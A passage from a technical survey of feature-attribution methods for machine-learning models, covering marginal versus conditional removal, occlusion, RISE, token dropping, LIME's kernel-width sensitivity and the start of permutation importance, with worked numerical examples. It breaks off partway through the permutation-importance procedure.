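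Some image methods remove a region by blurring it, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This removes fine details but barely changes a pixel in the middle of a large, even area, because its neighbours are much like it. Covert and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which remains visible after blurring. If a classifier still recognises it, its pixels get low scores even when the prediction depends on them.

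When LIME replaces a categorical value in tabular data, it never draws the original category. If x₁ can only be +1 or −1, the replacement is always the opposite value, so the original can still be inferred from it. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), removing x₁ this way changes the output by 4, twice the change under marginal removal. By default, LIME also divides numerical columns into ranges and draws the replacement from a different range, so an applicant in the lowest income range always gets a higher income. The scores therefore measure the effect of changing a value rather than withholding it.

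### A copied feature

Marginal and conditional removal differ most when one feature duplicates another. This example uses the same two identical features and label, 2X₁, as the previous section, but the model is now f = 2X₁, which does not use X₂. The table gives F(x_S) at (1, 1) and the resulting scores.

| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
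| X₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Leave-one-out scores (X₁, X₂)** | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Shapley values (X₁, X₂)** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The columns differ only in the row for X₂. Marginal removal draws X₁ independently of X₂, so half the draws produce the input (−1, 1), which never occurs in the data. Conditional removal sets X₁ to 1, because X₁ is always 1 when X₂ = 1. Retraining produces a new model that uses the copy, X₂.

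With conditional removal, the leave-one-out score of X₁ is zero because its copy, X₂, replaces it perfectly, even though the model uses only X₁. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two, so X₂ gets half even though the model never uses it. Janzing and colleagues argue against conditional removal with an almost identical example.

### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. In the real world, income and missed payments may influence each other, but changing the number in the income column does not change the number in the missed-payments column. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the inputs one has set, which is what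 marginal removal does. The argument requires no knowledge of how the real characteristics influence one another, only that the inputs cause the output.

They also tested both kinds of removal on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. Shapley values under marginal removal came closer to α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which they took as the correct score. But marginal removal gives exactly this formula for a linear model, apart from sampling error, so the experiment shows how far conditional scores can depart from the formula without testing whether the formula is the right target. Aas and colleagues take the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so they warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for linear models.

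Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional removal gives credit to features the model does not use. Their linear diabetes model uses three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness review, an auditor could therefore conclude that a model uses a feature its developers deliberately excluded. They also show that conditional scores can move in the wrong direction. Let f = 100x + y, and suppose the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1, but the Shapley value of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y is evidence of a high output.

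Supporters of conditional removal can accept these calculations without conceding an error, because y = 0 really does indicate a high output. Covert and colleagues give the most general argument for conditional removal, treating F(x_S) as the model's estimate of the label from partial information. By the laws of probability, the estimate from income alone must then be the average of the estimates from income and missed payments together, weighted by how common each number of missed payments is at that income. Only conditional removal satisfies this rule for the actual distribution of the data. A fixed reference satisfies it only for an imaginary population in which every customer has the reference values, and QII only for one in which the features are independent.

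This argument is sound if the user wants F(x_S) to be such an estimate, but a user who wants to know what the program does with its inputs has no reason to want one. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional removal can make unused features look important and that other approaches may be better for studying the model's mechanism. They also cite psychological research in which people who imagined how a bad event might have turned out differently preferred to change its surprising features. Conditional removal is similar in that it gives plausible alternatives more weight, but the research describes how people assign blame, not how a model works.

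The more serious objection to marginal removal is that it can give the model off-distribution inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's outputs at implausible combinations of feature values have little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly says that fixed references and marginal removal put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data.

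A second model for the copied feature, g = 5X₂ − 3X₁, gives the same output as f = 2X₁ for every input that occurs, because X₂ always equals X₁. Conditional removal gives both models leave-one-out scores of (0, 0). Marginal removal gives f scores of (2, 0) and g scores of (−3, 5) at (1, 1). If X₂ always matches X₁ in future inputs too, the difference between the models can't affect the bank's customers, and the score of −3 comes entirely from inputs that nobody will ever submit. But if a software fault stops the bank from updating one of the columns, f and g will give different predictions, and only marginal removal would have revealed this risk to the developer. Conditional removal also requires an estimated distribution, so in practice its scores can contain errors that come from neither the model nor the data.

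The choice therefore depends on what the user wants to learn. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses ethnicity should use marginal removal, since a feature the model never uses always scores zero. A score of zero doesn't show that the model treats ethnic groups alike, because it may use postcodes that reveal ethnicity. Conditional Shapley values can reveal this indirect link if ethnicity is among the features scored, as Covert and colleagues suggest for detecting bias from sensitive attributes. However, they can't show whether the model uses ethnicity itself or a related feature. An auditor who needs to answer both questions should compute both kinds of score, and check whether the marginal scores depend on implausible inputs.

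*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses the real-world causal relations between features. If X₁ causes its copy X₂, setting X₂ leaves X₁ unchanged, and the Shapley values for f = 2X₁ at (1, 1) are (2, 0). If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₂ also sets X₁, and the values are (1, 1), because X₂ now affects the output through X₁. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional", although it ignores these causal effects, so readers have to check which kind of intervention a paper means. The causal approach also needs a graph of which features cause which, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. A bank might be confident that losing a job lowers income, but it would struggle to reliably work out the causal relations among thirty columns of customer data.

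## Occlusion and related methods that blank out parts of one input

A classifier that labels a photograph "dog" may have detected the dog, or it may depend on the grass around it. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across test images and recorded how the output changed. Their procedure, known as occlusion, works as follows:

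1. Choose a patch size, a fill colour and a stride, which is the number of pixels between one position of the patch and the next.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the output for one class.
3. Cover the top left corner with the patch, run the model again and record how far the output falls.
4. Restore the corner, move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has visited every position.
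5. Draw the falls as a heatmap. Where patches overlap, give each pixel the average over the patches that covered it.

The score of a patch P is f(x) − f(x with P filled). This is a local, output-based leave-one-out score, with patches as the features and the fill colour as the reference value. (Zeiler and Fergus mapped the remaining probability instead of the fall, so low values mark the important areas in their maps.)

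A 64 by 64 patch moved across a 224 by 224 image with a stride of 8 has (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in total. Including the intact image, that takes 442 model runs. Halving the stride to 4 raises the total to 1,682 runs. With a stride of 8, a pixel near the centre falls under 64 patch positions but a corner pixel falls under only one, so the map is smoother in the middle.

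Zeiler and Fergus showed maps for three images. Hiding a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if a nearby ball remained visible. In a picture of a car, one internal feature responded most strongly to the text on the car, but the network's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The maps show that the network used the objects in these images, but three examples are too few to establish how often it relies on the background.

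Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* that the probability of a class such as "pomeranian" can fall either because there is less evidence for it or because there is more evidence for another class. They therefore mapped both the probabilities and the class scores from which the network computes them. For a photograph of an elephant, the score maps looked alike for three types of elephant, while the probability maps highlighted the ears, which distinguished one type from the others.

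### The colour of the patch

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tested how well different colours hide part of an image. They divided 100 photographs into 5 to 40 segments each and covered a growing number of segments in random combinations. Six of their eight colourings used a single colour (black, white, red, green, blue or pink). Another gave each segment a random colour, and the last filled each segment with its own mean colour, as LIME does. They measured the squared change in the probability of the original top class.

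The mean colour changed the probability less than any other colouring, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller. A small segment is often nearly uniform, so filling it with its mean colour barely alters it, and the steps in colour between neighbouring segments preserve the outlines of objects. The classifier gave one picture an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When all but one segment were filled with their mean colours, the probability was still 77%, but when they were filled with black it fell to 9%.

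The 77% is good evidence that the mean colour failed to remove the dog. The 9% is harder to interpret, because an almost entirely black picture is off-distribution, which may account for part of the fall. The experiment is a reason to avoid mean colours for small segments, but it doesn't show which solid colour is best, because the solid colours gave similar results on average. Any one of them could still favour a particular class.

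Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, trained an additional network to score each altered image from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the training data, and multiplied the classifier's probability by that score. This makes sense for methods that average outputs over many altered images, because images unlike the training data then count for less. It is riskier for occlusion if the corrected output is subtracted from the original output. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 both before and after a patch is covered, and the altered image has a resemblance score of 0.5. The corrected output is 0.45, so the patch would get a score of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, although covering it didn't change the classifier's output.

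### Plausible pixels instead of a solid colour

Prediction difference analysis is a variant of occlusion that replaces the removed values with draws from a probability distribution. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced it in 2008 for single features, drawing each replacement from the feature's marginal distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to images by removing whole patches and drawing the replacements conditional on the surrounding pixels. They assumed that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in an image. This let them fit one Gaussian distribution to 14 by 14 patches and use it to redraw the inner 10 by 10 pixels given the two-pixel border around them.

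The method redraws each patch ten times and averages the resulting class probabilities. It then compares this average with the original probability in log-odds:

score = log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(average after removal)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, for example, parts of the body counted against "cockatoo", probably because they were evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf.

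Zintgraf and colleagues moved the patch one pixel at a time. A 224 by 224 image has 215² = 46,225 positions for a 10 by 10 patch, so ten draws at each position require over 460,000 model runs. Processing one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

Maps made with conditional draws concentrated more on the object than maps made with marginal draws. But Zintgraf and colleagues judged this by eye, and a map that matches the object isn't necessarily faithful to the model. Conditional draws also lower the scores of pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. As with blurring, a patch in a large, uniform area can therefore score near zero even if the classifier depends on the area as a whole.

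### The loss instead of the output

CXPlain keeps the fixed fill value but measures the loss, ε. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, start from the leave-one-out score of each feature i:

Δεᵢ = ε(without i) − ε(all features)

They divide each Δεᵢ by the sum over all features, so that the scores add up to 1, and train a second model to predict these shares from the input alone. Computing the shares requires labels, but the trained explainer can explain a prediction before the outcome is known. With N training examples and p features, computing the shares takes N(p + 1) runs of the original model, or 197,000 runs for 1,000 images divided into 196 patches. Each new explanation then takes a single run of the explainer.

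The division causes trouble when a feature increases the loss. For the earlier model f = 2X₁ + X₂ with the label 2X₁, setting X₁ to zero at (1, 1) changes the squared error by 0 and setting X₂ to zero changes it by −1. The sum is −1, so the formula gives X₁ a share of 0 and X₂ a share of 1, even though X₂ makes the prediction worse. At (1, −1) the changes are 8 and −1, and the shares are 8/7 and −1/7, which aren't valid proportions. A developer who uses CXPlain should inspect the raw changes in loss and decide how to treat negative ones before normalising.

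Schwab and Karlen also train several explainers on random resamples of the data and report the range of their scores. A wide range means the explainers disagree, but they can agree even when the fill value is unsuitable, because they all learned from inputs masked with it.

### When the evidence is redundant

All three methods use leave-one-out scores, which can miss redundant evidence, as with the bank's two income columns. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 1) and reference value 0. Covering x₁ leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and covering x₂ also leaves 1, so both features score 0, even though covering both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if an image shows two dogs and either one is enough for the classifier to output "dog", occlusion could produce a blank map.

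A larger patch may cover both dogs and reveal the drop in the model's output, but the map then can't show which part of the patch mattered. A square patch also can't cover two distant dogs without hiding everything between them. Testing every pair of smaller patches avoids this, but 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and three copies of the evidence would require testing triples.

RISE covers many random regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over the random masks M that keep it:

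S(pixel) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M keeps the pixel]

Here x ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black. To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, smoothly enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, and crops it at a random position. The smooth enlargement leaves some pixels dimmed rather than black. It also avoids sharp edges and reduces the number of possible masks, so fewer samples give a good estimate.

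The table shows the scores for max(x₁, x₂) when masks keep each feature with probability ½. The model ignores the third feature, x₃.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, average output when kept | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average when kept minus average when removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

RISE ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃, but its scores have no natural zero. The model ignores x₃, yet x₃ gets 0.75, the average output over all masks. If we subtract from each feature's score the average output when that feature is removed, the ranking stays the same and ignored features score 0. The scores here become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are also the Shapley values.

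Random masks become less effective as more features carry the same evidence. If m features carry it and each mask keeps a feature with probability p, the difference in the last row is (1 − p)^(m−1). With m = 5, this is only 0.06 when p = ½, but 0.66 when p = 0.1. Masks that hide more of the image therefore detect redundant evidence better, but they produce stranger inputs.

Random masks also take more computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, compared with 442 runs for the sliding patch above. They acknowledge that some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

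### Dropping a part outright

A convolutional network, such as the one Zeiler and Fergus tested, slides small filters across the whole image, so every pixel needs a value. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes removing a region by dropping its tokens, which avoids having to choose a fill colour.

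*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) drops one token at a time to look for models that rely on the background. The transformer divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 tokens, so this takes 197 runs, including one on the full image. Kang and colleagues divided the average score of the tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average score of those inside, and treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of spurious evidence. They found that models with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on the background.

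Redundancy can distort this ratio. If any one of several tokens is enough to identify a dog, the tokens inside the box all score near zero, and even a watermark with a slight effect can push the ratio above 1. A large ratio therefore needs a second test that drops the whole background at once.

*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps discarding tokens until the prediction changes, for instance from "polyp" to "no polyp". This can uncover redundant evidence, since dropping x₁ from max(x₁, x₂) makes x₂ essential. But if the method rescores every remaining token at each step, discarding 20 of 196 tokens takes more than 3,700 model runs.

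Dropping a token can also remove more than information about the pixels beneath it. Some transformers store information about the whole image in a few "sink" tokens. Many models have extra tokens for this, but SigLIP 2 uses ordinary patch tokens, often in the background. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) ran several networks and, partway through, kept only random square regions that held about 10% of the patch tokens. They scored each token by the average output when it was kept minus the average when it was removed. Protecting the five tokens with the largest values in SigLIP 2 from removal reduced the influence attributed to areas outside the object by up to 62%. A high score in the background may therefore mean that the network stored information there, not that it used the background's pixels.

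Working inside the network takes less computation, because the early layers run only once per image. At the midpoint of a 12-layer network, 1,000 draws take about as much as 47 full runs. But this requires access to the model's internals, so it is no longer a black-box method.

Language models can accept shorter inputs, so a user can delete a passage from the context, the text that accompanies a question. The leave-one-out scores in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) use the log-probability of the model's response as the value function. If deleting a passage lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the passage's score is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies a similar score, averaged over the tokens of the response, to the earlier steps of an AI agent's work. It also measures the effect of adding each step in order. If two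 steps are redundant, this second measure would give the first one all the credit.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can identify the source of a claim, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Leave-one-out scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and deleting the whole context reached 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model tested, slightly below leave-one-out.

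The likely reason is that a language model can repeat a fact from another passage or from its training. If m stands for what it learned in training, the output is like max(x₁, x₂, m) with m = 1. Deleting any or all of the passages leaves the output at 1, so larger deletions and Shapley values also give every passage a score of zero. These scores correctly measure the effect of deletion, but they don't show which source the model used. A developer who needs to know could change a date in the passage and check whether the answer changes with it.

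## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many parts of an input at once, as RISE does, but it then fits a simple model to the outputs and reports the coefficients as scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

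L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates the black box f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In the usual version g is linear, and L is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts z keeps. D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x. Ω is infinite if g has more than K non-zero coefficients, so it limits the length of the explanation.

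The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words.
2. Draw a random number of parts to keep, choose them at random and write down the list z′.
3. Turn z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, run the model and record f(z).
4. Repeat this many times, and weight each copy by its closeness to x.
5. Select K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.
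6. Report each coefficient as the score of its part.

LIME's scores are output-based because the loss it minimises compares g with the black box's output, and no step of the procedure uses the true label y. If the model is wrong about an applicant, LIME explains that incorrect output.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would not have found this flaw in the data.

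### Tables, text and images

For text, the parts are words, and LIME deletes the ones it switches off. For images, the parts are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME covers the ones it switches off with a solid colour. The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of superpixels can explain that label, because the tint covers the whole image.

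Tables need an extra step because a number such as income has no natural "off" state. LIME divides each numerical column into ranges, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. For each column, it draws a range at random and then a value within that range. The column counts as kept (1) if the new value falls in the same range as the original, and as changed (0) otherwise. Sokol and Flach point out that this makes the conversion ambiguous. A list of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one altered sentence, or one altered image once the fill colour is fixed, but to many rows of a table, which adds randomness to the fit.

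The Python version uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, as its default simple model (documentation, *lime package*). For tables, if the user doesn't set a kernel width, it uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns (source code notes, *lime tabular*). The R version sets the number of altered copies to 5,000 for tables and text and 1,000 for images (manual, *Package 'lime'*). It also uses a different distance for tables by default, so a kernel width from one version can't be reused in the other.

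Specialists report LIME's default width differently. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) give it as 0.75 times the number of columns, rather than 0.75 times the square root of that number. For twelve columns, the width is then 9 instead of 2.6. Anyone who publishes LIME scores should therefore state the width as a number.

### How local is a local explanation?

The loan example shows how the width changes the scores. Suppose LIME fits a linear model to the example's four outputs (0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30) and multiplies a copy's weight by a constant for each feature removed from it.

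| Multiplier for each removed feature | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.41 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The top row contains the Shapley values and the bottom row the leave-one-out scores, to two decimals. A narrow neighbourhood gives most of the weight to copies close to the applicant, so each feature gets nearly all of the joint penalty. The middle row uses the default width for a table with two columns. (With more than two features, equal weights no longer give Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses special weights to obtain them.)

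With more columns, the default neighbourhood is hardly local. In a table with twelve numerical columns, a random draw lands in a column's original range a quarter of the time, so the average altered row differs from the original in nine columns. By the kernel formula above, a row with m changed columns gets the weight exp(−m/6.75). This weight falls so slowly as m grows that weighting lowers the average number of changed columns only from 9 to about 8.7. The scores therefore describe how the model treats rows that share about three of the twelve ranges with the person's row.

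A function of one variable makes the effect exact. Let f(x) = x³ and explain the output at x = 0, where the true slope is 0. Instead of using ranges, draw samples from a Gaussian centred on 0 and fit a straight line. If s is the effective standard deviation of the samples, after weighting, the fitted slope is

E[x · x³] / E[x²] = 3s⁴ / s² = 3s²

With s = 0.1 the slope is 0.03, and with s = 1 it is 3. Both are correct least-squares fits to the same function at the same point. A user would conclude that x hardly matters from the first slope and that it matters a great deal from the second.

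The effective s depends on both the sampling and the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg use the kernel exp(−D²/2ν²), with width ν. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1 and ν = 1, then s² = ½ and the slope is 1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues omit the 2 in the exponent, so a width of 1 gives s² = ⅓ and a slope of 1. The sampling distribution, distance, kernel formula and width together set how local the explanation is, so a report needs to state all four.

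Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. A poor fit is a useful warning, but this measure can't determine the right width. In the cubic example, the line accounts for 60% of the variance in the outputs whatever the value of s.

### What a coefficient means for a linear model

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients that LIME should give on tabular data when the black box is linear. They assumed Gaussian data, measured distance on the original values and left out the penalty on complexity. Each coefficient is then proportional to the black box's slope for that feature, and the coefficient of a feature the black box doesn't use approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

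However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. The formula for the coefficient multiplies the slope by a difference: the feature's weighted average inside the range containing the input, minus its weighted average outside that range. For f = x, with equal weights and standard Gaussian data split into quartiles, the slope is 1 everywhere, but the coefficient is −1.69 if the input lies in the lowest quartile, −0.43 in the second, 0.43 in the third and 1.69 in the highest. A negative score for a low income therefore means that a low income lowers the output compared with other incomes, not that earning more would lower it.

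LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features and 10,000 samples. With a width of ν = 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ a coefficient of about −4.1, even though the model relies on them equally. With ν = 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ became zero, but that of x₁ did not. This happened because the weighted averages of x₂ inside and outside its range coincided at that width, not because the width was too small in general. A developer can guard against this by repeating the explanation at several widths.

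Later analyses extended these results to LIME's default settings and to other data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found the same good behaviour for linear models, but misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do. Such models are common for tables, so the result for linear models applies to few of the black boxes that people want to explain. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for LIME's word coefficients and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, a superpixel's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the model's slope along a path from a reference image to the original.

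### Instability and its remedies

Because LIME draws its altered inputs at random, two runs with the same settings can give different scores. More samples reduce this variation. In the cubic example with s = 1, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.65 with 100 samples and 0.09 with 5,000. But the estimates converge to 3 instead of the true slope of 0, because adding samples doesn't make the explanation more local.

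The number of samples LIME needs depends on the number of features. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME comes close to its limit if the number of samples exceeds a bound containing the factor 2^(4d), where d is the number of features. For 20 features, this factor alone is about 10²⁴. Fewer samples may be enough. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model of house prices with 13 features, 20 runs of only 1,000 samples each gave coefficients close to the predicted values.

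Changing the width causes a different kind of instability. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) explained a random forest trained on German credit data with 20 features. When they halved the width from the median distance between data points, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Neither width was obviously wrong, so a bank could have told an applicant either that such a feature helped her or that it hurt her.

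Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the variation between runs. DLIME makes the procedure deterministic, and S-LIME uses statistical theory to estimate how many samples a stable explanation needs. Another option is to draw samples directly from a narrow neighbourhood, so that few of them get weights near zero. Fixing the random seed is easiest, but it only hides the error, because every run then uses the same sample. Running LIME with several seeds and reporting the spread, then repeating this at other kernel widths, is more informative.

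Stable scores can still miss real differences between models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict wine quality and kept the 27 whose error was within 15% of the best. LIME gave pairs of these models different top features in fewer than 0.1% of cases, compared with 12% for SHAP. They leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes the models look alike. A wide default neighbourhood could make them look alike, since models with similar accuracy on the same data probably behave similarly on average. Repeating the experiment with narrower kernels would test this.

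LIME matched or beat SHAP in most of their other comparisons. When they shifted each feature by the same amount, LIME's scores ranked the resulting changes in output slightly better than SHAP's on both datasets. The rank correlations were 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP on California house values, and 0.31 and 0.29 on wine.

### Other methods as local fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model must match the black box's outputs or its slopes.

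| Method | Altered inputs | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features removed, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
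| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |

The cubic example uses C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. SmoothGrad averages the slope of the black box over noisy copies of the input. The slope of x³ is 3x², and its average over the same samples is 3s², the same slope C-LIME gives. So two methods from different families give identical results when they use the same neighbourhood, while C-LIME's own result changes with the neighbourhood.

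Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the black box is more complicated than the simple model, then any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other. The line with slope 0.03 is accurate for x³ near 0, but at x = 1 it predicts 0.03 where the output is 1. Asking for the best local explanation therefore makes little sense without naming a neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, concluding that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about the model unless the developer can vouch that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input.

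Han and colleagues choose among the methods by requiring that an explanation recover the black box when the black box is linear. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1), methods that add noise return the weights, 2 and 1, while methods that replace features with zeros return the weights multiplied by the inputs, 6 and 1. They therefore recommend methods that add noise for continuous data, and experiments on life expectancy and home loan data confirmed the pattern.

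This requirement suits a user who wants to know how sensitive the output is to small changes. It is less convincing for the refused applicant, because 6 and 1 are the correct contributions relative to a reference of zero. A better argument against switching features on and off is that it can miss behaviour between the two values. If f = sin(πx) and x = 1, the output is 0 both before and after x is replaced by 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though the slope there is −π.

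The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. The methods that did best in each test were those that alter inputs the same way the test did. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best when the test replaced features with zero, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when it added noise.

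### Credit for features the output does not depend on

Amoukou and Brunel argue that both LIME and local Shapley values have a more basic flaw. In their view, a local method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor is statistically related to a feature that does. Their main example has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ otherwise

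If x₆ is negative, the output is x₁ + x₂, and changing x₃ has no effect as long as x₆ stays the same. Yet x₃ gets a Shapley value of ¼x₃, because X₃ is added before X₆ in half of all orders. In those orders, the sign of X₆ is not yet fixed when X₃ is added, so X₃ has an even chance of affecting the output, and its contribution is ½x₃. By the same reasoning, x₁ gets ¾x₁.

The calculation is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than Amoukou and Brunel's claim that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. Their definition of global relevance covers only the features that decide which formula applies, so X₃ counts as globally irrelevant even though the output depends on it for half of all inputs. X₅, which the model never uses, gets exactly zero under their own formula. The example therefore shows only that Shapley values can credit features that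 are inactive for this input.

The paper's evidence on LIME is weaker. The paper plots LIME's scores for X₁ and X₃ in a version of the model whose stated coefficients for both are zero, so it uses neither feature. Non-zero scores are more likely to be sampling error than credit carried over from the other formula. LIME draws each column independently and weights each sample by a product of one factor per column, so the score of an unused column should approach zero with more samples. LIME does credit X₃ when its coefficient is not zero, because some altered inputs cross the threshold at X₆ = 0. A narrower kernel reduces this credit if distance is measured on the original values.

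Amoukou and Brunel also counted how often each method's two top-ranked features were the two in use, leaving X₆ out. They report 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME, against 97% for their own method, which scores features within regions where the model behaves similarly. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives active features a multiplier of ¾ and inactive ones ¼. With uniform inputs, the active features should therefore fill about 80% of the top two places. Finding the cause of the gap would require rerunning the experiment.

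Whether the credit for x₃ is a mistake depends on the question being asked. If X₆ records whether an applicant is self-employed, and she might become self-employed, then a feature that matters only for the self-employed is relevant to her. If she wants to know what affects her output in her current situation, x₃ should score zero, as it does with a leave-one-out score that uses marginal removal.

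### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs over the whole dataset, without weighting points by their closeness to any one input. Like LIME, it is output-based, and LIME's linear fit approaches a linear global surrogate as the neighbourhood grows to cover all the data. For x³ with standard Gaussian data, the linear surrogate has a slope of 3. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa, and that it is hard to find a simple model that is faithful to a complex one everywhere. In the six-feature example, a linear surrogate gives X₁ to X₄ coefficients of ½ each and X₆ a coefficient of 0, although X₆ decides which formula applies. The surrogate accounts for only half of the variance in the outputs, a sign that the developer should not rely on it. A surrogate that first splits the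 data on the sign of X₆ and then fits a line on each side would reproduce the model exactly.

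## Permutation importance and its conditional and retrained variants

A global surrogate doesn't show which columns the bank's model needs in order to predict repayment accurately. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling one column at a time, so that most records contain another customer's value, and recording how much the error rises. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced it for forests of decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply the same idea to any model and call the result model reliance. The procedure is short:

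1. Run the model on labelled data and record the average loss, e₀.
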